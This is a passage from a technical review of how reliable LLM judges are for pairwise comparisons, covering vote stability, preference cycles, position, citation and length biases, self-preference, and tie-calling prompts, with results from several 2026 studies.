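Yagubyan used the 50 trials to estimate how many votes it takes to get a stable verdict. A single vote matched the judge's 50-trial verdict 86.6% of the time. Three votes raised this to about 90%, and 11 votes raised it to 95%. On the 15 least stable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and 50 votes were not enough to reach 95%.

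The mean flip rate understates how many votes are needed. If every pair had a flip rate of 13.6%, three independent votes would recover the usual verdict 95% of the time. The real pairs needed more votes because a few of them produced most of the flips. With two possible verdicts, a pair with a 40% flip rate needs about 65 votes to reach 95%, and one with a 46% flip rate needs about 420. GPT-4o-mini had two pairs at 46%, a split of 27 to 23 over 50 trials, so the usual verdict on those pairs may itself be due to chance.

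Recovering a judge's usual verdict does not guarantee that the verdict is right. Yagubyan had no reference labels and counted the flipped verdicts as incorrect, which assumes that the judge's majority is always right. The table shows how often a majority is right if the votes are independent.

| Chance that one vote is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 93% |
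| 55% | 57% | 63% | 76% |
| 45% | 43% | 37% | 24% |

Voting pushes the result towards whichever verdict the judge already favours. In the last row, a small bias makes the wrong verdict slightly more likely than the right one, so extra votes make the final answer more likely to be wrong. The majority verdict from 51 votes will also look very stable, so a developer could easily believe the label is sound.

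A judge's average accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much voting will help. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time on half of the close pairs and 45% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority of 11 votes is right 97% of the time on the first half and 37% on the second, or 67% overall, which is below the 75% in the table. With unlimited votes, the judge would get all of the first half right and all of the second half wrong, so its accuracy would be 50%, lower than with a single vote.

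Some judges are highly repeatable but inaccurate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0 and repeated the judgements three to five times for 16 of them. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench (1 means perfect repetition). It also had the strongest position bias of the 21 and picked the right answer on only 64.5% of JudgeBench's pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable, at 0.977, but scored 96.4% on JudgeBench.

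That last figure is much higher than the 80.9% that Tan and colleagues reported for o3-mini, but the two are not directly comparable. Norman and colleagues take one verdict per pair and probably leave out the judge's ties, while Tan and colleagues require the verdict to hold in both orders. GPT-4o scores 66.7% under the looser rule and 56.6% under the stricter one. But a difference of that size would not explain all of Gemini's lead, so the best judges of 2026 have very likely improved at finding checkable errors.

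Voting over identical runs is mostly a waste of money with judges this steady. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict every time on 87.5% of its Arena-Hard comparisons, and more repeats at the same settings are unlikely to change many of those verdicts. Repeats are more useful for finding the unstable pairs, which a developer could then send to a stronger labeller.

### Cycles

Comparing three answers in pairs can expose errors that repeating the same comparison misses. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits all three verdicts. Assuming the answers have a true order of quality, at least one verdict must be wrong, even if the judge would give the same three verdicts every time.

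Counting cycles doesn't require checking every group of three. In a group without a cycle, exactly one answer beats both of the others. In a cycle, each answer wins once. So the number of cycles among n answers is the number of groups of three minus the number of times that one answer beats two others:

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w(w − 1)/2

Here w is the number of wins for each answer, and the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose five answers win 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 comparisons. There are 10 groups of three, and the sum is 6 + 3 = 9, which leaves one cycle, among the bottom three answers. Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the largest possible number. The maximum for five answers is 5, so the coefficient here is 0.8. A judge that flips a coin for every pair produces cycles in a quarter of the groups of three, on average.

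Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that cycles are more common among close answers, in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had a judge compare answers from three models at a time to the AlpacaEval prompts, in both orders, twice each. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of prompts produced a cycle when the three models were far apart in overall quality, and 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21% to 23% of prompts in both conditions, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. The study used one set of three models for each condition and, like Zheng and colleagues, measured closeness between whole models, not between individual answers.

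Despite these cycles, Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no case among 20 models where GPT-4-Turbo preferred model A to B, B to C and C to A on average. However, the size of the wins was inconsistent enough that the ranking depended on which model served as the baseline. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Changing the instructions seems less promising. *ELSPR* (2025) describes the gains from six alternative prompt templates as limited, and proposes filtering cyclic preferences out of the data used to train judges.

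*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) examines how the share of three-item groups that form cycles changes with the number of items, n. It first derives what the Bradley–Terry model predicts for items spaced at equal steps of quality. Adding items lengthens the scale, so most groups contain items far apart, which a judge rarely misorders. Nearly all cycles then come from close neighbours. The number of cycles grows in proportion to n while the number of groups grows in proportion to n³, so doubling the number of items cuts the share of cycles to about a quarter.

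Real data did not follow this prediction. Three small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters compared people by how urgently they needed housing or emergency care. The groups contained 325 to 698 people, and the models judged 40% of the possible pairs. Pokharel and colleagues took random subsets of each group and found that the share of cycles stayed roughly constant as the subsets grew.

The flat line is weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. Three people drawn at random from a random subset are a random three from the whole group, so the expected share of cycles is the same at every size, even for a judge that follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The predicted fall depends on each new item extending the range of quality, but larger subsets of one group mostly fill in the same range. The result also means that a modest random sample of items is enough to estimate how often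 a judge produces cycles.

A low share of cycles does not guarantee accuracy or similar rankings from one run to the next. A judge that always prefers the longer answer, for example, will never produce a cycle unless two answers are the same length. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B gave the most similar rankings across runs on all four datasets, but had the most cycles on three of them.

### When to keep only the direction of a verdict

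Open models can give a probability with each verdict, such as 0.95 or 0.52 for A. A developer who wants to rank several answers can fit a Bradley–Terry model to these probabilities, or round each one to a win or loss first. Rounding seems a bad idea for close pairs because it discards the information that 0.52 was nearly a tie, but it can help when the probabilities are unreliable, since a mistake at 0.95 then counts no more than one at 0.52.

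Qian, Sun and colleagues (*Who can we trust?*, 2026) compared the two methods using eight open models as judges, each with 9 billion parameters or fewer. They had each judge compare 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles, then measured how well the resulting rankings correlated with human scores. For single judges, rounding often worked as well as keeping the probabilities, or better, and it usually helped most where the judge produced many cycles. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rounding raised the correlation for coherence from 44.8% to 51.4%. Mistral 7B was an exception, because it produced many cycles but its probabilities still gave better coherence rankings.

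Pooling all eight judges reversed the result. Averaged over four aspects of quality, the probabilities gave a correlation of 49.4% and the rounded verdicts 47.3%, presumably because some of the judges' errors cancelled out. So a developer should probably keep only the direction of each comparison when using one inconsistent judge, but keep the probabilities when using a panel or a fairly consistent judge. Nobody has shown that this holds for much stronger judges, and many commercial models don't provide the probabilities.

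Qian and colleagues also weighted the judges unequally. Their method estimates a noise scale for each judge along with the ranking, without human labels, and gives less weight to judges that fit a common ranking poorly. This raised the pooled correlation to 50.5%. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, had reached 50.4% alone, so the panel's main advantage was not needing to know beforehand which judge was best.

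### Different judges

Changing the judge alters verdicts more than running the same judge again. In Yagubyan's study, the most common verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini agreed on 22 of the 29 pairs (76%), although both models came from OpenAI. On one of the other pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer in all 50 trials and GPT-4.1-mini chose the second in 90% of them, so more votes from either judge would not have resolved the disagreement.

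Ayyagari found a similar contrast in whole rankings, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average tau of 0.96. Between different judges, tau ranged from 0.42 to 0.87. The lowest value was for Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which put about 13 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Agreement was higher on AlpacaEval 2, where tau ranged from 0.87 to 0.96. Part of the disagreement on Arena-Hard may come from a length limit that cut off some answers, since judges may penalise unfinished answers differently.

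Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings of two models, such as a newer model beating an older one. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run of every judge. Gemini was also the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. This could be self-preference or another effect of the cut-off answers.

For a close pair, asking a different model is therefore usually more useful than running the first one again, because another run will probably repeat the first model's mistake and a different model may not. A shared bias remains a problem, though. If most of a panel consistently prefers longer answers, Qian and colleagues' method will treat those judges as more reliable, and only reference labels from outside the panel can reveal the error.

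## Which features other than quality decide close comparisons?

A judge that makes the same mistake on every run is often responding to something other than quality, such as which answer comes first in the prompt or which one is longer. In the Bradley–Terry model, a feature like this adds a constant to d, the quality gap in units of the judge's noise. If the constant for the first position is b, then:

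P(better output wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b))) when it comes first

P(better output wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − b))) when it comes second

The table shows what b = 0.5 does to a close pair and to a pair that is far apart.

| Quality gap d | Better output first | Better output second | Average of both orders | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 43% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 87% | 88% |

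The bias is the same size in both rows, but it reverses the more likely verdict only in the first. The reversal happens whenever d is smaller than b. Averaging the two orders removes almost all of the effect.

Averaging the verdicts from both orders does not reduce a bias towards length, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap. Suppose a judge has no position bias but adds 0.5 for the longer answer, and the worse output is the longer one. At d = 0.2, the better output then wins 43% of the time in each order. Keeping only the verdicts that hold in both orders raises the error rate from 57% to about 65%.

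### Position

Zheng and colleagues tested position bias on very close pairs by having GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of these pairs, favoured the first answer on 30.0%, and favoured the second on 5.0%. Claude v1 was consistent on only 23.8% and favoured the first answer on 75.0%. Its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, so part of its bias was towards the name "Assistant A". *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) uses "selection bias" to mean verdicts that change with the options' labels or positions.

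GPT-4's consistency also depended on the gap in strength between the models it was judging. It was 67.5% for GPT-3.5 against Claude v1, which were similar in strength, and 98.8% for GPT-3.5 against the much weaker LLaMA-13B. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) cites other experiments in which position bias varied with the quality gap. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency on the similar answers from 65.0% to 77.5% but hardly changed its agreement with humans.

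The rate of contradictions is a poor measure of position bias, because noise also causes contradictions. At d = 0.2, a judge with no bias at all contradicts itself across the two orders on about half of pairs, and a bias of 0.5 raises that only to 52%. The direction of the contradictions is more informative. With the bias, the judge picks the first answer both times on 38% of pairs and the second both times on 14%. If the noise in the two verdicts is independent, the ratio of these rates doesn't depend on the quality gap:

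b = ½ × ln(first answer both times / second answer both times)

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts needed for this formula. Three judges, run at temperature 0, compared pairs of summaries from SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries with human scores. It also estimates each judge's position bias with a fuller statistical model that allows for ties. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates position bias for the same three judges on short factual answers. In the table, a negative number means a preference for the second answer, and the *BayesJudge* estimates are doubled to put them on the same scale as b.

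| Judge | First answer both times | Second answer both times | b from these counts | b in BayesJudge | b on factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −3.3 | −4.7 | 0.05 |

The simple formula agrees well with the fuller model for the first two judges. For Haiku, one of the counts is only one pair, so no method can estimate the size of the bias precisely, but it is certainly very large on the summaries. Haiku chose the summary shown second in both orders on 794 pairs, apparently out of 1,000. With b = −4.7, a much better summary (d = 2) would win only 6% of the time when shown first. Haiku had almost no position bias on the factual answers.

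A judge's position bias therefore seems to depend on the task and the prompt as well as the model. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the second answer in both of these studies, but towards the first in Yagubyan's. There, the first answer won most of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 21 of the 29 close pairs, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of the 29, which could easily be chance. A developer should measure the bias on the pairs and prompt that the judge will be given.

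Testing a judge with two copies of the same answer isn't enough to rule out position bias, because a judge can easily notice that the texts are identical. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, ran this test 1,200 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 400 times with DeepSeek V4-Flash, and every verdict was a tie. They conclude that order affects these judges only when one of the answers has citations. But on the factual answers, where the two texts differed, Sonnet 4.6 had an estimated bias of 1.4 towards the first. Zheng and colleagues' judges also declared a tie on every identical pair, and still had strong position bias on answers that were only similar.

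### Citations

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, to measure how much citations sway a judge when they add no information. It includes 200 answer pairs based on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 200 based on FinQA, whose questions require calculations from financial reports. One question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The plain answer is yes, with the evidence that both were American. The cited answer adds a block that repeats this evidence with source labels.

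With an ordinary prompt asking which response was better overall, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version in 85.8% of 1,200 judgements on the HotpotQA pairs. It called a tie in the other 14.2% and never chose the plain version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the cited version 50.9% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%, and nearly all of their other judgements were ties. The FinQA results were similar, at 83.5% for GPT-5.5, 42.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 44.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Swapping the order of the answers would not have exposed GPT-5.5's preference for citations, because its rate differed by only 2.7 points between the two orders.

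To find out what caused the preference, Zhao and colleagues added one part of the citation block at a time. The table shows the altered answer's win rate minus the plain answer's, in percentage points, over 400 comparisons for each judge and version.

| Added to the plain answer | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full citation block | +74.2 | +51.5 | +46.8 |
| Source labels only | +58.8 | +28.2 | +9.5 |
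| Citation layout with no informative content | −48.0 | −2.0 | +11.8 |
| Sentence numbers only | −4.5 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Evidence text only | −83.8 | −1.2 | −16.5 |
| Filler text | −99.5 | −99.8 | −92.2 |

Source labels had the largest positive effect of any single part. The extra evidence text had a strong negative effect on GPT-5.5's choices when it had no labels, presumably because it was redundant, but a positive effect as part of a full citation. The full block's lead for GPT-5.5 is smaller in this test than in the main test, possibly because the main test used three wordings of the prompt and this one apparently used only one.

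*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) had already listed "authority bias", the tendency of authoritative references to sway a judge, among about a dozen judge biases. But the preference for citations may not be entirely a bias. A reader may reasonably want to know where a claim comes from, and the prompt didn't limit the judge to correctness. Zhao and colleagues accept that citations are part of quality when the task calls for traceable answers. The 85.8% figure is an error rate only if the right verdict on these pairs is a tie.

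The models no longer preferred the cited answer when the quality gap was larger. In another 100 HotpotQA pairs, the plain answer gave all the supporting evidence, while the cited one omitted or weakened a necessary step. Two human annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs. Even with the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose it in every comparison and DeepSeek in 99.5%. In a further 100 pairs, the plain answer was only slightly more specific, and the annotators called nearly all of them ties. GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 50.5% of the time in these pairs. This pattern is what the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a constant bias. However, the researchers built the pairs from templates, which may have made the missing step easy to spot.

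Instructing the judge to ignore citations removed the preference, but the strictest instructions also produced ties on pairs with a real difference.

### Length, formatting and repetition

The results for filler text show that longer answers don't always have an advantage. Judges seem to favour text that appears to add substance. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list above the original. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, but GPT-4 did so in only 8.7%.

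Padding is more likely to sway a labeller when it is less obvious. In a preliminary test by Xu, Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini penalised obvious filler, but when two answers had equal content, it always preferred the one with added authoritative-sounding clauses. It also preferred answers with headings and lists in every pair that differed only in formatting.

Repetition can also make a labeller less likely to choose an answer. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) studied "echo", where a model fails to stop after its final answer and repeats itself or starts answering new questions. They took 500 pairs of answers from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, in which neither answer had this fault. OpenAI's o3 chose answer A in 65% of the pairs. Adding three copies of the question and answer to the end of A lowered that share to 29%, and adding them to B instead raised it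 to 81%.

The effect was much smaller when only one of the two answers was correct. In 108 such pairs, moving the repetition from B to A lowered A's chance of winning by 7 percentage points, compared with 52 for the full set. Remeli and Hardt say that the effect disappears on these pairs, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 21-point drop to a 6-point rise, so a moderate effect is still possible. Their result suggests that o3 judged mainly by correctness and turned to tidiness when correctness didn't separate the answers.

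Whether penalising echo counts as a bias depends on the purpose of the labels. A user would probably prefer the answer without echo, so the penalty is appropriate if the labels stand for overall quality but an error if they stand for correctness.

### Why comparisons alone can't separate bias from quality

Developers often try to correct for length by adding a length term to a Bradley–Terry model. This term is supposed to measure the length bias, and the remaining scores are supposed to measure quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues show that this doesn't work without a further assumption.

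Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 62% of the time, whichever is shown first. On the log-odds scale, the long answer's advantage is about 0.5, which is the sum of its quality advantage and the judge's length bias. The long answer may be better by 0.5 with no length bias, equally good with a length bias of 0.5, or worse by 0.5 with a length bias of 1. All three predict 62%, so further comparisons of the two answers would measure the sum more precisely but would not separate quality from length bias.

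Comparing the two answers with many others doesn't help either. The model for any pair, with output a shown first, is:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_a − q_b + c(x_a − x_b) + k)))

Here q is quality, x is 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the bias towards elaboration, and k is the bias towards the first position. Because each answer has only one length, we can add a constant to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtract it from c without changing any of the probabilities, so the data cannot determine c. They can determine k, because the same two answers can appear in both orders.

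Xu, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts from four open models. Changing c and refitting the qualities did not change how well the model fitted the data, even in the largest sets, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. When software estimates length bias from such data, the estimate comes from an assumption built into the method, usually that length and true quality are unrelated. The method then treats any tendency of longer answers to win as bias.

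That assumption was true by design in their main experiment, which covered fifteen judges. Each set contained 30 answers to a factual question, built from true and false statements. Some answers also had the empty elaboration, independently of their quality. A perfect ranking would put the five answers without a false statement at the top. The last two columns give the share of those five that the actual ranking put there, without and with the correction for bias.

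| Judge | Sets | Elaboration bias | First-position bias | Found, uncorrected | Found, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 1.45 | 1.08 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 1.32 | −1.30 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 1.00 | −2.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.98 | −0.84 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 3 | 0.63 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
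| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.46 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.38 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0.22 | −0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 1.74 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

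The bias correction helped the first five judges, although only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant on their own. Swapping the order and taking a majority vote found 61% of the best answers, the same as no correction, while the bias correction found 85%.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the strongest judges have no verbosity bias, at least with this prompt. That reading is generous, because they tested those judges on only one to three sets each, and every answer outside the top five contained an error that a strong judge could find. An elaboration bias of 0.46, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is too small to matter on such pairs. But on a pair with d = 0.2, elaboration in the worse output would cut the better output's chance of winning from 55% to 44%. GPT-5.5's preference for citations also suggests that presentation can still sway strong judges when the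 content is equal.

The correction does harm when length and quality go together. On SummEval, where humans tended to give longer summaries higher scores, the share of the best summaries found fell from 52% to 43% with the correction. In simulations, the correction stopped helping when the correlation between quality and elaboration reached about 0.45, though this threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 in other configurations.

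Showing the judge a terse and an elaborated version of the same content can avoid this assumption. The two versions are equally good, so any consistent preference between them measures the bias directly. In the 48 sets, this made the bias measurable, and more comparisons then gave better estimates. TraceJudgeBench uses the same idea for citations. The method still assumes that the rewriting leaves quality unchanged, which is easier to defend for an empty clause than for a source label.

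Some trusted labels can also help measure and correct a labeller's biases. Xu, Zeng and colleagues used LLMBar, a set of human-labelled pairs that includes adversarial subsets whose worse answer is superficially attractive. On one of those subsets, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, while the human label favoured it 13% of the time. A correction for length and formatting, fitted to the human labels, raised agreement with them from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where length was a fair guide, agreement went from 94% to 93%.

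A smaller number of trusted labels can at least show whether a correction is safe. One rule applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With 10 or more labels, the rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials on 60 sets of answers. But even with 40 labels, it applied the correction in only 59% of the trials where it would have helped.

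### Self-preference

A judge may also favour answers from its own model or model family. Zheng and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human votes and found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, while Claude v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. However, both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so they could not establish that self-preference was the cause.

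Self-preference is hard to isolate because a model's answers differ from others in length, layout and wording as well as in origin. They may also be better, since developers tend to choose strong models as judges. Rewriting an answer in another model's style would separate style from origin, but Zheng and colleagues point out that this is hard to do without changing the answer's quality.

Remeli and Hardt tried a statistical correction instead. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to rank models on five benchmarks, and added a self-preference term for answers from OpenAI models. The rankings changed little. But this term seems to have the same problem as the length term. With a single judge, a model either belongs to the judge's family or doesn't, so raising the estimated strength of every OpenAI model has the same effect as raising the self-preference term. Because the two can't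 be separated using these comparisons, the small change in rankings is weak evidence that self-preference is small.

The correct answers to the benchmark questions provide a better test for bias towards OpenAI models. On four of the five benchmarks, the uncorrected ranking ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently from their actual accuracy. A large bias is therefore unlikely, at least on questions with a definite answer. This doesn't rule out a preference for OpenAI models when two answers are equally correct.

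### When the errors cancel in a ranking

A bias can decide many individual comparisons and still have little effect on a ranking of whole systems, because the errors cancel to the extent that the favoured feature is equally common in each system's answers. Suppose two systems are equally good and the judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer answer winning. If each system gives the longer answer half the time, both win 50% overall. If one gives the longer answer 70% of the time, it wins 55%, and if it always does, it wins 62%.

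Position bias is the easiest to cancel, because the developer can randomise the order. Claude Opus 4.8 has an estimated position bias of 1.36. If a leaderboard always put its baseline model first, a judge with that bias would give an equally good challenger only 20% of the wins.

In about 58% of the comparisons behind Remeli and Hardt's rankings, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness alone could not have decided those comparisons. Even so, adding terms for length and formatting changed the rankings little. These terms avoid the problem with the self-preference term because a model's answers vary in length and layout from question to question.

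Comparisons that correctness couldn't settle still helped rank the models. Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking and the accuracy ranking was 0.68 using only those comparisons, and 0.80 using all of them. The more accurate model tended to win even when both answers were wrong. Echo partly explains this, because weak models did it more often. It appeared in 97.8% of answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and in none from GPT-4o. Penalising echo correctly moved weak models down the ranking, although it didn't help decide which of two answers was correct.

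Remeli and Hardt's result may be less reassuring for systems that are nearly equal, because they removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. On one benchmark, putting these models back lowered tau only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.82, but that figure covers all 41 models and mostly reflects pairs that are far apart. They also didn't test systems tuned to win comparisons.

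TraceJudgeBench includes a ranking where the errors could not cancel. Four versions of a system answered 200 questions, and each version's score was its percentage of wins, with ties counting as half. Under GPT-5.5, complete answers scored 66.6 without citations and 98.2 with them. The gap was smaller under Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76.8 and 89.3) and DeepSeek V4-Flash (80.1 and 82.5). When GPT-5.5 reduced both answers to their content before comparing them, the scores were 83.0 without citations and 83.2 with them. Incomplete answers with citations scored 15.8 under GPT-5.5.

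Zhang, Meng and colleagues used three judges that all leaned towards the second answer, so a simple vote among them in a single order would have kept the bias. They suggest that combining judges cancels position biases, but their method works because it shows each pair in both orders and estimates each judge's bias.

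## When should the model declare a tie, and can its confidence be trusted?

A judge told to ignore citations, length and polish has fewer cues for choosing between two close outputs, and it may declare a tie. A tie is correct if the outputs are equally good. It is reasonable if people are split or barely see a difference, although it may hide strong preferences on both sides. If most people can see that one output is better, the tie hides a real difference.

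How readily a judge should declare a tie also depends on what a tie is worth. Suppose a right verdict is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and a tie t. A judge that is right with probability p should name a winner whenever p is greater than t. Many benchmarks count a tie as half right, so a judge scores best by naming a winner even when its preference is slight. A developer who would rather discard a pair than mislabel it might set t at 0.8, so the judge should call a tie whenever it is less than 80% sure. This rule works only if the judge's confidence matches how often it is right.

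The prompt must also allow ties. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave five open models 1,000 pairs each and counted a tie as detecting that the two outputs were equal. The models named a winner every time when the prompt had no tie option, but declared ties on 71% to 94% of the pairs with two other prompts that allowed them.

### Five prompts, from mild to strict

Zhao and colleagues used five increasingly strict prompts to test how instructions affect ties. The first asks which response is better overall. The second adds a warning not to prefer a response merely because it appears to cite sources. The third tells the judge to ignore presentation unless it changes correctness or adds necessary information. The fourth puts correctness first and allows more complete evidence or reasoning to break ties. The fifth requires a tie whenever both responses give the same correct final answer, even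 if one has more complete reasoning.

They used the two sets of 100 HotpotQA pairs described earlier, in which both answers reach the same correct conclusion. In the moderate-gap set, the cited answer lacks a necessary step, and the annotators called only 9% of pairs ties. In the slight-gap set, the plain answer is only slightly more specific, and at least one annotator called a tie on 96% of pairs. The table gives the percentage of moderate-gap comparisons in which each judge chose the better answer, with every pair shown in both orders. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

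| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Warning about citations | 100.0 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Ignore presentation | 99.0 | 91.0 | 82.5 | 89.5 | 97.0 |
| Correctness first | 99.0 | 71.5 | 79.0 | 90.0 | 43.0 |
| Tie if final answers match | 2.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 25.5 | 52.0 |

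The prompt in the last row told the judges to call a tie on exactly these pairs, so the collapse there doesn't show that they missed the difference. Zhao and colleagues present that prompt as a stress test, not a recommendation. The results for the fourth prompt are more worrying. It lets the judge prefer the more complete answer, yet Claude called a tie in 28.5% of comparisons, DeepSeek in 21.0% and Gemma in 57.0%.

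Counted by pair, Claude tied on 42 of the 100 and DeepSeek on 33. These counts are higher because a pair evidently counts as tied if the judge calls a tie in either order. Claude must therefore have tied in both orders on only 15 pairs, and DeepSeek on 9. On the other tied pairs, 27 for Claude and 24 for DeepSeek, the judge chose the more complete answer in one order and called a tie in the other. A developer who ran both orders could have used that one preference to pick a winner.

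The judges' ties on moderate gaps were also only weakly related to the annotators' ties. The annotators had called a tie on about 12% of the pairs that Claude tied and 15% of those that DeepSeek tied, compared with 9% of all the pairs.

On slight gaps, the three commercial judges called a tie on nearly every pair under the third and fourth prompts, and matched the annotators on 94% to 96% of pairs. A judge that always called a tie would have matched them about as often, so comparing slight gaps with moderate ones is more informative. Under the fourth prompt, GPT-5.5 called a tie in 99% of comparisons on slight gaps and 1% on moderate gaps, so it can clearly tell the two apart.

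The mildest warning seems to have been enough to remove most of the citation preference. On slight gaps without the warning, the worse, cited answer won 50.5% of comparisons for GPT-5.5, 24.5% for DeepSeek and 10.0% for Claude. With the warning, it won none. The warning lowered accuracy on moderate gaps by at most 3 percentage points.

The effect of a stricter prompt depends on how the two answers differ as well as on the judge. Zhao and colleagues built another 50 pairs from FinQA, in which the worse answer omits a step of the calculation. Under the fourth prompt, Claude chose the better answer in 94% of comparisons and DeepSeek in only 46%, although DeepSeek had done better than Claude on the HotpotQA pairs. Rewording the third and fourth prompts hardly changed Claude's results on the FinQA pairs, but a version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced only ties.

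### Removing the presentation before judging

Zhao and colleagues also tried a method that calls the model twice. The first call turns both answers into records with fixed fields, such as the final answer, supporting facts, reasoning links, missing support and unsupported claims. It leaves out source labels and citation formatting. The second call compares the records without seeing the original answers. The records have to keep the evidence and reasoning, because a version that kept only what bears on correctness could lose real differences in quality.

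On moderate gaps, this method chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons across the five judges. On the pairs that differed only in their citations, the three commercial judges called a tie every time. When one answer had the wrong conclusion, GPT-5.5 still chose the correct one in 97.7% of 300 comparisons, Claude in 98.0% and DeepSeek in 93.0%. Zhao and colleagues say accuracy on such pairs stayed at 93% or above across the settings they report, but their printed table covers only the two-call method. They leave the strictest prompt's results on these pairs to a supplement.

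The method costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, or about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons at GPT-5.5's prices. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the first call may do part of the judging. If a record lists missing support for only one answer, the second call has little left to decide. The high scores therefore don't prove that hiding the presentation helped.

It's also unclear whether most developers need a second call. With the mild warning, the five judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of pairs with a moderate gap, the same range as the two-call method, at about a fifth of the cost. The evidence for the two-call method is stronger on fully equivalent pairs, because the published results for those pairs don't include the mild warning. A developer could test the warning on a few dozen such pairs before paying for the second call.

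### Ties inferred from contradictions

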